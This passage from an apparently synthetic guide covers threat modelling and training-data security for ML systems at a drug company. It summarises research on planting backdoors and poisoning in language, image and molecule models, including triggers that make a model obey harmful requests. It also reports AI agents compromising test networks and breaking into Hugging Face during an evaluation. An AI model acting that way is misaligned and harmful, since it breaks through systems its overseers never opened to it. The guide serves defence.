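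No threat catalogue is complete. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. Some were missing from ATLAS, including ways to steal models through commercial language-model services. The counts may be inexact because a language model extracted much of the information from the papers. A bigger limitation for a drug company is that neither STRIDE nor ATLAS covers how a wrong decision affects a medicine.

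### Who should be in the room

A security specialist can lead the sessions, but the people who understand the process have to attend. For System A, that means a data scientist, an automation engineer, a process engineer, a line operator and someone from the quality unit. The supplier should join the discussion of its own machine.

Security specialists, process engineers and line operators can each notice different risks when they build a threat model together. For example, on a line where a model inspects images of vials, the vials might pass the reject gate 200 milliseconds apart. If an intruder delays the reject signal by that long, the gate removes the vial behind the defective one, even though the image is genuine, the model's decision is right and the message is unaltered. A security specialist might record the delay as a minor denial of service, whereas a process engineer would recognise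 that it sends cracked vials to packaging. A line operator might add that staff ask for a more lenient threshold when the machine rejects too many good vials. An attacker could provoke that request by dirtying a lens.

In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap in medicine. They argue that security assessments concentrate on flaws in algorithms, hardware and software, and often overlook how an attack on connected equipment could lead a model to harm a patient. They examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 vulnerable to false data through such equipment.

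Mitra and colleagues favour STPA-Sec (system-theoretic process analysis for security), which treats a system as layers of control that include its human operators. A team using the method identifies unsafe actions and looks for their causes. In System A, the unsafe action is letting a defective vial through, and the cause could be the model, the image, the threshold or the timing of the signal. Mitra and colleagues studied medical devices, not factories, but a vial inspector has a similar chain from sensor to model to physical action.

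Zhang and colleagues describe in unusual detail who did what when they built a threat model for their pedestrian detection system. A security engineer led the sessions, the system's architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified weaknesses in the model pipeline. The security engineer then estimated how likely each threat was, the architect judged its effect on the system, and an operations engineer estimated the practical consequences. Zhang and colleagues mention no road safety specialist, although the system exists to protect pedestrians. A drug company that left out its quality unit would make the same mistake.

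### Ranking the threats to System A

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers often rank equipment failures by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A team can rank attacks the same way, but past failure rates are a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack because attackers choose when and where to act.

The table uses scores from 1 to 5. The first number is harm to patients, the second is likelihood, and the third is the difficulty of noticing the attack in time to prevent harm. The scores are illustrative judgements about an invented system before it has any of the listed controls.

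| Threat to System A | Score | Control | Owner | Latest stage to add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a labelling account marks cracked vials as acceptable (tampering) | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | A second person independently labels a sample, including many defects | Quality unit | Before training |
| The supplier's starting model contains a backdoor (tampering) | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 | Use a starting model of known provenance, or train without one | Data science lead | Before training |
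| An intruder uses the supplier's maintenance account to change the rejection threshold (elevation of privilege) | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 | Open the connection only on request; the quality unit approves every change of threshold | Automation engineer | Before release |
| An intruder on the factory network replaces camera images (spoofing) | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 | Cameras sign their images | Automation engineer | Before buying cameras |
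| An intruder delays the reject signal (denial of service) | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 | The gate tracks each vial's position and stops the line if a signal is late | Process engineer | Before buying the gate |
| An intruder swaps the weights on the inspection computer (tampering) | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 | The computer checks the weights at every start | Automation engineer | Before release |
| An insider changes labels and erases the evidence (repudiation) | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | Personal accounts, and a log that labellers and data scientists cannot edit | Quality unit | Before labelling |
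| An extortion group disables the inspection computer (denial of service) | 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 | A spare computer and a tested procedure for human inspection | Production manager | Any time, under change control |
| A competitor copies the images or weights (information disclosure) | 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 | Restrict and log exports | IT security | Any time, but it cannot recall earlier copies |

The company has to decide on five of the nine controls before training starts, including two when it chooses equipment. A team that waited until the model worked would therefore miss the cheapest time to address four of the top five threats.

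The scores are less exact than the multiplied totals make them look. If the team lowered the likelihood of false labels from 3 to 2, that threat's total would fall from 60 to 40 and its rank from first to joint third. A sensible rule is to use the ranking to decide what to discuss first, and to require a control for any threat with a harm score of 5, whatever its total. That requirement covers the first six rows.

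The ranking also depends on the medicine. Extortion scores low in the table on the assumption that the company has weeks of stock. If it had only a few days' stock and no other company made the product, a stoppage could deprive patients of treatment. The harm score might then be 5, and the third score 4 because noticing the attack would no longer prevent the shortage. At 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, extortion would move from the bottom of the table to the top.

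Teams should be pessimistic about detecting intrusions unless they have tested their ability to do so. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which CISA's testers gained deep access to the networks of two infrastructure operators. One operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other's noticed nothing. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the exercises show that having a security team does not guarantee detection.

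### How the ranking changes for System B

Compounds go through laboratory and animal tests after System B predicts their toxicity and before any patient receives them, so the harm score here measures losses to the company and to the partner that supplied some of the compounds. Because the two systems' scores measure different things, only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Threat | System A | System B | Control for System B, and its owner | Latest stage to add it |
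|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the training data | 8 | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | A separate, restricted store for the partner's compounds (data manager) | Before the partner sends them |
| Someone copies the weights | 8 | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 | Keep the weights on a server that answers queries but allows no downloads (IT security) | Before training |
| A user works out whether a compound was in the training data | 1 × 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 | A training method that limits what the model reveals (data science lead) | Before training |
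| A permitted user builds a copy from the model's answers | 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | Limits on queries, and a review of unusual use (model owner) | Any time |
| Someone falsifies labels | 60 | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | Compare a sample with the original laboratory results (lead toxicologist) | Before training |
| The starting model contains a backdoor | 50 | 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 | Use a starting model of known provenance (data science lead) | Before training |
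| An extortion group disables the system | 8 | 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 | Tested backups (IT security) | Any time |

The two systems' threats rank in almost opposite order. False labels and a backdoored starting model are the top two threats for System A but rank fifth and sixth for System B, behind four ways of losing secrets. Secrecy matters more for System B because its data, if copied, would reveal years of two companies' chemistry, while System A's images would reveal little more than what cracked glass looks like.

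System B also has different adversaries. The team should worry most about competitors, states and people with legitimate access, including scientists about to leave for another company. It should also invite the partner's representative, because the company might underestimate the harm from losing someone else's compounds. The most important decision is whether to train on the partner's data at all, and the two companies have to make it before training starts.

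### What happens when teams try it

Research on threat modelling for AI is recent and small in scale. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 candidate papers and narrowed them to eight. They took three methods from those eight papers and applied each to the same real system at a small company, which used language models to read customers' emails and attachments and to write market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows.

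The researchers compared the results with a widely used list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to this system. The method closest to STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection. The other two methods covered four each. All three methods missed threats from the software supply chain and from giving a model too much freedom to act. The comparison covers only one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which risks, but it still gives a drug company good reason to discuss suppliers separately, whichever method it uses.

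Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software tool, on all seven questions. They gave every method its lowest marks for finding threats that involve human behaviour. One wrote about data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers also wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to the ticketing system they already used to track their work. They had not applied the methods themselves, so their ratings reflect first impressions of how easy the methods would be to use.

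In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals to find out who worries about attacks on machine learning. They recruited participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Concern was associated with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not significantly with education (p = 0.101) or work experience (p = 0.056) in machine learning.

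This is weak evidence that data scientists cannot be relied on to raise security threats unprompted. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, so that comparison depends on the two who had not. The researchers also tested six associations, and neither result for security would pass a standard correction for multiple tests, which would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Examples like the delayed reject signal, which need knowledge from several fields, better support the case for mixed teams.

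Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of their framework, SecMLOps, is the most technical of these studies. They applied STRIDE to 16 elements of the pedestrian detection system and rated each of the 96 resulting combinations of element and threat for likelihood and impact. They rated only six as highly likely, and five of these concerned the source of the camera images or the flow that brings them into the system. Many of the worst threats to System A also enter with the data.

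Zhang and colleagues then chose defences for the main threats and tested them against one poisoning attack and two kinds of evasion attack, using a public set of street scenes with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. They concluded that a properly defended model could keep acceptable performance against attacks of limited strength. They also set a policy that a model must retain at least 80% of its normal performance under such attacks.

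The experiment shows that a team can turn a threat model into specific defences and measure them. It was not designed to test whether the threat model itself was good. To test that, researchers would need to give the same system to several teams, some using the framework and some not, and compare the threats each team missed.

### Why separate threats can combine

A ranked table treats each threat as if it happened alone. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on machine learning, describes two forms of collusion, in which one adversary carries out an attack and another uses the results.

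In the first, someone interferes with training to make a later attack on the finished model easier. For instance, poisoned data can make a model memorise its training examples more strongly, which widens the gap between its behaviour on examples it has seen and on new ones. Membership inference depends on that gap. In System B, a person who could add data to the training set might therefore help someone else, who could only submit queries, discover which compounds the partner had supplied.

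In the second form, both attacks take place after training, and the first supplies knowledge that the second needs. An attacker looking for an input that fools a model may send many queries and discard most of the answers. Someone who wants to copy the model could use those answers, so the two attackers could split the cost of the queries. A single attacker could also carry out both steps. Duddu and colleagues predicted several combinations that nobody had studied and confirmed five of them in experiments. They showed that such combinations are technically possible, but not that criminals use them.

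This affects the bottom row of System A's table, where copying the weights scored only 8 because it harms no patient directly. But a thief with the weights could test altered images in private and send the factory only those that worked. The score for replaced images might then rise from 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 to 5 × 3 × 5 = 75, which would put that threat first. Restricting access to System A's weights therefore protects patients as well as commercial interests.

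Teams can look for such links by checking, for each pair of threats, whether success in one would make the other easier. Nine threats make 36 pairs, which a team could get through in an afternoon. If the team finds a link, it should give the enabling threat at least as high a priority as the threat it enables.

### Why assumptions about attackers expire

Likelihood scores depend on assumptions about what attackers can do, such as that only a skilled team with several weeks could cross from the office network to the factory. Those assumptions can become outdated while a company is still validating its system.

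The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, without human help and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the first model to finish one of the institute's easier simulations succeeded in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

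The conditions favoured the attacker because the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The network represented a company's office systems, not a factory. On a different set of tests using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

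Even so, the result should worry anyone who relies on a threat model. Zero Energy's designers had built one and put the network through a security design review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They left no way in on purpose, but the models found routes they had not planned. A drug company's threat model will have gaps too, so the company also needs controls that work however an intruder got in, such as testing System A with known defective vials before each batch.

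Safeguards on commercial models offer only temporary reassurance. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trail closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap persists, open-weight models with similar abilities and easily removed safeguards could appear in the first half of 2027.

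Forecasts of this progress have quickly become outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over an 18-month project to build and validate a system, task length would grow about fivefold at the first rate and fourteenfold at the second.

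*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. A team can make this easier by writing next to each likelihood score the assumption behind it, with a date and the name of its reviewer. The team should check these assumptions at least once a year and whenever a result like AISI's contradicts one.

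Three of the threats to System A require a skilled intruder on the factory network: replaced images, a delayed reject signal and swapped weights. If the team later raised the likelihood of all three from 2 to 4, replaced images would score 80 and move from fourth place to first, and the other two would tie with false labels at 60. By then the company might already have bought cameras that cannot sign their images. The team should therefore judge controls that are only practical early on mainly by the harm they would prevent, because its likelihood estimates may become outdated while the equipment is still in use.

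## How to keep tampered data and components out of training

The two highest-scoring threats to System A, false labels and a backdoor in the supplier's starting model, both take effect during training. The company therefore has to control all the data, starting models and software used in a training run.

### How tampered data gets in

An attacker can change the labels, change the inputs, or plant false material in an outside source that the company will copy.

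Changing labels is the simplest way to tamper with training data. An attacker may change them at random or relabel examples of one class as another, such as cracked vials as acceptable. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains that random changes are easier to notice because they conflict with everything else the model is learning, which lowers its overall accuracy. A targeted change, by contrast, mostly affects one kind of error.

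Attackers can alter the inputs and leave every label correct. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that use training examples crafted so that the model represents them almost identically to a chosen target. The model then misclassifies the target, although an expert who reviewed the training labels would find no mistake. Liu and colleagues note that these "clean-label" attacks tend to succeed less often, because the altered features may be too faint for the model to learn. Many backdoors combine both methods by adding a trigger to an image and giving it a false label.

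In a drug company, tampering can start at the laboratory instrument. Suppose a plate reader measures how liver cells respond to a compound and exports the results as a spreadsheet to a shared folder. Anyone with access to the folder can edit the numbers before System B's developers import them. Someone could also change a calibration factor in the instrument, which would make even the original file wrong.

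Contract research organisations, which run tests and trials for drug companies, often send a summary table of results. The company cannot tell from the table alone whether someone changed a value at the contractor, in transit or after arrival. Public databases combine records from many laboratories, so a developer who downloads one also gets every contributor's mistakes and any deliberately false data.

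System A is most exposed to tampering through image labelling, because its labels are human judgements with no instrument readings behind them. In *Automated tomographic assessment of structural defects of freeze-dried pharmaceuticals* (Müller, Sack and colleagues, 2024), for example, two independent experts inspected 720 vials and graded each for defects such as cracks, shrinkage and foaming. The algorithm learned from these grades as ground truth, so anyone able to edit the table of grades could have changed what it treated as a crack.

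### How little poison a language model needs

The best evidence on how much training data an attacker must poison comes from language models. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001% of the text, with false claims about vaccines, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 AI-written articles. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

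Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution. The researchers also showed how an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's code, where programs collecting training text would find them but visitors would not see them.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall) and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). The method screens answers but does not repair the poisoned model. It would also help less with a new compound, because no database yet holds established facts about it.

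Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether poisoned documents have less effect in larger training sets. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

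The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one.

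The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. This result matters more to drug companies because they are more likely to fine-tune a language model than to train one from scratch. A company that adapts an assistant using its own deviation reports cannot rely on a large archive to make a few hundred planted reports harmless.

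The experiments trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and subtler ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Nobody has established that a near-constant number of examples suffices for models of images or molecules, so 250 examples should not become a safety threshold for System A or System B.

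### Evidence on molecules and inspection images

Much less research exists on the models that drug companies build themselves. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that, like System B, predict a compound's properties from its structure. They attached a small chemical fragment to some training molecules and gave those molecules a false label, aiming to make the trained model give the same label to any molecule carrying the fragment.

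They tested the attack on four public datasets covering passage into the brain, enzyme inhibition, side effects and toxicity. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 69% to 99% of test molecules carrying the fragment. Accuracy on ordinary molecules fell by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which a team might not notice if it had never trained a model on clean data for comparison.

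For System B, 10% would be 5,000 compounds, or half of what the partner company supplied. An attacker would probably need control of a whole data source to change that many. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack remained effective at rates as low as 1%, which would be 500 compounds.

A chemical trigger can be more useful to an attacker than a mark on a vial because the victim may supply it. If an attacker planted a backdoor that made System B classify every compound with a certain fragment as toxic, the company's own chemists would trigger it whenever they tested one of those compounds, and they might abandon the whole family. The attacker would need no access to System B after training.

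There appear to be no published poisoning experiments on vial inspection. In the closest work, from other industries, Liu and colleagues poisoned classifiers of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. The classifiers used federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of data. The attack used generated images that looked like one class but were labeled as another. Its success rate was on average 84% higher than that of three earlier attacks, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 9%.

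These conditions favored the attacker, who controlled 40% of the participants. A drug company whose factories shared a model would rarely face an attacker with that much control, and a model that lost several points of accuracy could fail validation. The experiment shows that defect classifiers are vulnerable to targeted poisoning, but it is weak evidence of how many false labels an attack on System A would need.

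*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated similar weaknesses in models trained on DNA. It recommends authenticated provenance, dataset integrity checks, version control for training data, and tests to find triggers.

### Controls from capture to training

When a camera or instrument creates a file, the software should record the device, time, sample, operator and method version, and compute a hash of the raw file before anyone can edit it. A contract research organisation should send the raw instrument files and their hashes along with its summary table. When the team downloads a public database, it should record the release number and download date, and keep its own copy and a hash of it.

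*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends documenting the sources of training data, the curation process and the quality filters applied. It compares this with drug manufacturers' duty to disclose where their ingredients come from. Provenance records expose data of unknown origin and edits made between capture and import, but not errors from a badly calibrated instrument or results that a contractor fabricated and fully documented.

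Once the team approves a dataset, it should list every image and label with its hash, then digitally sign the list. The signer uses a key that only they hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without a signature, an attacker who can edit both the labels and the list could change a label and replace its hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, includes signing trusted revisions of data among its ten steps, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

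The quality unit should hold the signing key, and the training software should check the dataset's signature before every run. The team should also compare each new version with the previous one before signing it. If someone changes 80 labels in an existing set of images from "crack" to "acceptable", the comparison shows all 80 changes to the person who signs. It doesn't help with false labels on new images, because those images have no earlier entry.

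Separating duties makes it harder for one person, or someone using one stolen account, to control every step. Zhang and colleagues assign responsibility for securing the data pipeline to data engineers and for securing the model to data scientists. A drug company can apply this through permissions that prevent labellers from signing a dataset or starting a training run, and prevent the people who train models from editing labels. A labeller could enter false labels despite these permissions, so System A still needs a second person to label the data independently, as set out in its threat model.

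The next control is to screen the dataset for records that look wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple screen that rejects a molecule if it is chemically impossible, or if its written formula and stored structure disagree. Only 5% to 26% of the poisoned records from four earlier attacks got through. On the toxicity data, the success rate of one of those attacks fell from 96% to 25%. Every record from the researchers' own attack got through, because that attack used only valid molecules.

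Statistical filters have the same weakness. Spectral Signatures looks for training examples that the model represents unusually. On the toxicity data, it cut the new attack's success rate to 29% when the researchers chose the fragment without considering how the altered molecules would look, but the rate stayed at 81% when they chose a fragment that made the molecules resemble genuine members of the target class. Another approach, Reject On Negative Impact, removes examples that lower a model's accuracy, so it is poorly suited to backdoors that don't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

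*AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned images in military applications, warns that the anomaly detectors factories already use to find faulty products may not be the best choice for screening training images. In System A, genuine defects are rare and look unusual, so such a detector would flag thousands of correctly labelled ones. It would not single out a cracked vial with a false label, which looks no stranger than any other cracked vial. The screen should therefore flag images for a person to review and never delete them automatically, or it will remove the rare examples that the model most needs.

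A trusted subset gives reviewers a better basis for checking labels. For System A, quality staff could photograph a few thousand vials themselves, have two experts label each one, confirm the cracks with a leak test, and store the images and labels where the labelling contractor cannot access them. The team then trains a small reference model on this subset and uses it to predict labels for the other images. Reviewers examine every image whose predicted label differs from the recorded one. This works well for finding cracks labelled as acceptable, provided the subset includes that type of crack, but poorly for finding clean-label poisoning, because the recorded labels are correct.

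The subset must itself be clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of contamination on a related method, which compares the inputs to a backdoored image model with a trusted set. The score is the chance that the method rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. With a clean trusted set, three versions of the method scored between 0.97 and 1.00. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.93. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. The method therefore tolerates a few bad examples, but the test used small everyday photographs and one main type of backdoor.

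### How many labels an audit has to check

Suppose someone relabels 80 of System A's defect images as acceptable. That is 2% of the defect images but only 0.04% of all 200,000 images. An auditor who picks labels at random must check about 7,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 80, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9996 to the power 7,500, or about 5%. Checking only images marked acceptable reduces the number only to about 7,300, because 98% of the images are in that group.

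The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every crack. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the audit must check about 9,400 labels. The number also depends heavily on how many labels the attacker changed. For the 400 false labels in the earlier example, checking about 1,500 would be enough.

The table compares the audit with other checks. The last row shows a hypothetical screen that flags 95% of the false labels and 5% of the images that really are acceptable.

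| Check | What it finds of the 80 false labels |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the signed record, if someone changed the labels after signing | All 80 |
| Comparison with the signed record, if someone changed them before signing | None |
| Random audit of 7,500 labels | Three on average, with a 95% chance of at least one |
| Second look at all 196,080 images marked acceptable | 80 if the reviewers recognise every crack, 64 if they recognise 80% |
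| Screen, followed by a review of everything it flags | 76, among about 9,900 flagged images |

Comparing the data with the signed record takes almost no effort and reveals every change made after signing, so a team should sign early, ideally as soon as each batch of labels arrives. The comparison can't detect changes made between labelling and signing.

A random audit shows whether a problem exists but does not fix it. An auditor who finds three cracked vials marked acceptable still has about 77 to find. The company should decide beforehand how to respond to such a finding. A sensible rule is to stop the training run after a single unexplained false label of this kind and search everything the same account labelled.

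The screen flags about 130 images for each false label it finds, but a random audit of the same size would find only about four of the 80 false labels. At five seconds an image, reviewing the flagged images would take about 14 hours. Rechecking every image marked acceptable would take 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person. A company might do this once for a critical system, though reviewers miss more cracks when they are tired.

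### Why a clean test set may not reveal a backdoor

Independent test data is the control that medicines inspectors know best. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 lets a company either capture test data after training or split it from a larger pool before training. For split data, the draft requires access restrictions and logs, and it forbids copies outside the protected store. The company must also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times. The number of uses matters because a team that keeps testing and adjusting a model on the same data gradually fits the model to that data.

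Under the rules, if test images are taken of physical objects, an object used in training, such as a vial, should not normally appear in the final test, even in a new photograph. If an organisation is too small to keep the test data from everyone who trains the model, a person who might have seen the data may work on training only when paired with a colleague who has not.

The draft also calls for a check on test labels that ensures "a very high degree of correctness", for example by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. This check can help expose poisoning in the training data too, if the test and training images come from the same pool. Suppose System A's test set contains 20,000 images from that pool, and false labels are equally common in both sets. About eight of the test labels would then be false, and reviewers who recognise every crack would almost certainly find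 at least one if they checked the full test set.

If the company skipped that check, the false labels would favour the corrupted model. The test would count eight errors against a sound model that rejected the eight cracked vials, and would count a model that had learned to accept them as correct.

Backdoors are harder to find because a model can pass a test on independent, correctly labelled data and still contain one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) traces the problem back to BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to a modest share of the training images and changed those images' labels. The trained model almost always gave patched images the attackers' label, but it remained accurate on images without the patch. Adding more vials with unmarked caps to System A's test set would therefore not expose the marked-cap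 backdoor described earlier.

*Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a customer outsources the development of a vision model and agrees to accept it if its accuracy on a validation set reaches a target. A dishonest developer can meet the target and still deliver a model with a backdoor. A drug company that buys a trained inspection model based on its test results faces the same risk.

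Draft Annex 22 would also have companies record which features of each test image contributed to the model's decision, for instance as a heat map. A heat map could show that the model relied on a mark on the cap instead of the glass, but only for an image that contained the mark. System A's requirement on irrelevant marks provides such images, but only for marks on its agreed list. Theorists have proved that under certain assumptions a backdoor can evade every practical test, so controls on data and suppliers remain necessary even when the model scores well.

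### Pretrained models

System A's developers started with a model from the machine's supplier. Attackers can tamper with such a model without touching any training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes changing 1.1% of a language model's weights to plant false biomedical facts. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

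Molecule generators are vulnerable too. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) studied generators that start from random noise and refine it step by step into a molecule. Acting as attackers, they fine-tuned a public model on molecules containing a chosen fragment. The altered model generated normal molecules unless it started from noise the attacker had prepared, in which case the molecules contained the fragment. Neither further fine-tuning nor removing parts of the network reliably eliminated the backdoor. The attacker also had to control the starting noise, so a company that runs the model with its own, separately checked software is less exposed.

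A backdoor in a starting model may survive a company's own training. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the three main methods for making language models safe, including fine-tuning. In Souly's experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. These results concern different models and backdoors, and neither gives System A's developers a reason to assume that 200,000 clean images would repair a tampered starting model.

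Establishing where the model came from is safer. The team should download an exact version from the original publisher, check the publisher's signature or compare the hash with one obtained through a separate channel, and keep an internal copy for all later work. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. That breach is reason enough to verify anything downloaded from such a site. If the hash matches, the company knows it has the file the publisher released, but not whether the publisher's training data was clean.

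Public documentation for AI models is often incomplete. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviews a 2022 study of model cards, the short documents meant to describe a model's training, uses and limits. Fewer than half of the models studied had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. Appel proposes adding a security section to the standard formats. Until publishers adopt something similar, a drug company will usually have to ask them for security information.

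Goh and colleagues recommend that the company then test the model independently for backdoors. If a model passes the earlier checks but fails this test, they recommend escalating the case rather than just rejecting the model, because the failure may point to a sophisticated attack. Medicines manufacturers already escalate unexpected test results. If nobody can account for the starting model's origin, the fallback in System A's threat model is to train without one, which may require more images or reduce accuracy somewhat.

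### Libraries, file formats and suppliers

Training code relies on many software libraries, most of them written by outsiders. System B's developers, for example, would probably use an open-source chemistry toolkit such as RDKit to turn written formulas into structures. A tampered library can alter even signed data, because it handles the data after the signature check. It could swap labels in memory while every file on disk still matched its hash.

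The team should treat software libraries like any other input. It can keep approved versions in an internal store, record their hashes, and run training on computers that cannot download anything from the internet. Using fixed versions also makes the training run easier to reproduce for validation. But fixed versions keep their known flaws until somebody updates them, so the team has to follow security notices for every library in the store.

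Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models in the PyTorch library, contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add instructions that run other programs. These can do damage before anyone tests the model. Some shared models also come with Python scripts that the loading software runs if the user permits it.

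Loading a model file in some formats, such as pickle, can run malicious code hidden in it. Companies can avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats that store only numbers and a description of their layout, such as safetensors. If a supplier offers nothing but a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated computer that holds no company data. Conversion does not change the weights, so a backdoor in them would remain.

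A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every library in a system with its version, hash and supplier. For a learned component, it should also list the starting model, each dataset version and the labelling contractor. An inventory saves time when tampering is reported, though it does not detect tampering itself. If a publisher announces that a model release was compromised, a company can find every affected system with one search of its inventories. Otherwise, it has to ask each team, and some of the people who built the systems may have left.

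The inventory also shows which suppliers deserve an audit. Under draft Annex 22, a drug company should have and review the documentation on how a model was trained, validated and tested, even if a supplier did all the work. The draft of Annex 11 strengthens the requirements for overseeing suppliers, as GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide Chapter 4, Annex 11 and New Annex 22* notes. For System A, the auditors should ask the machine's supplier:

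- where the starting model and its training images came from;
- who could change the images, labels or weights, and what records exist of their changes;
- whether the supplier signs its datasets and models, and who holds the keys;
- which subcontractors label images or maintain the training computers.

An auditor reviews a supplier's procedures and a sample of its records a few days a year, and cannot find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. The contract should therefore cover the time between audits. It can require the supplier to give notice before changing a model, dataset or subcontractor, to report intrusions promptly, and to deliver a signed list of hashes with every release.

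Some suppliers will refuse to say where their starting model came from, perhaps because they licensed it from someone else. The company can then test the finished system on defective vials that the supplier has never seen, and add an independent check after the model on the production line. It should also record in the risk assessment that the starting model's origin is unknown and who accepted that risk, so that an investigator who later finds System A passing cracked vials knows to examine the starting model.

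## How to stop a trained model from revealing its training data

A trained model can leak secrets from its training data even if the company has kept that data clean, signed and securely stored. In the threat model for System B, the hypothetical liver toxicity predictor, the third-ranked threat was membership inference, in which a user allowed to submit compounds works out from the predictions whether a particular compound was in the training data.

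### Why a model gives away its training data

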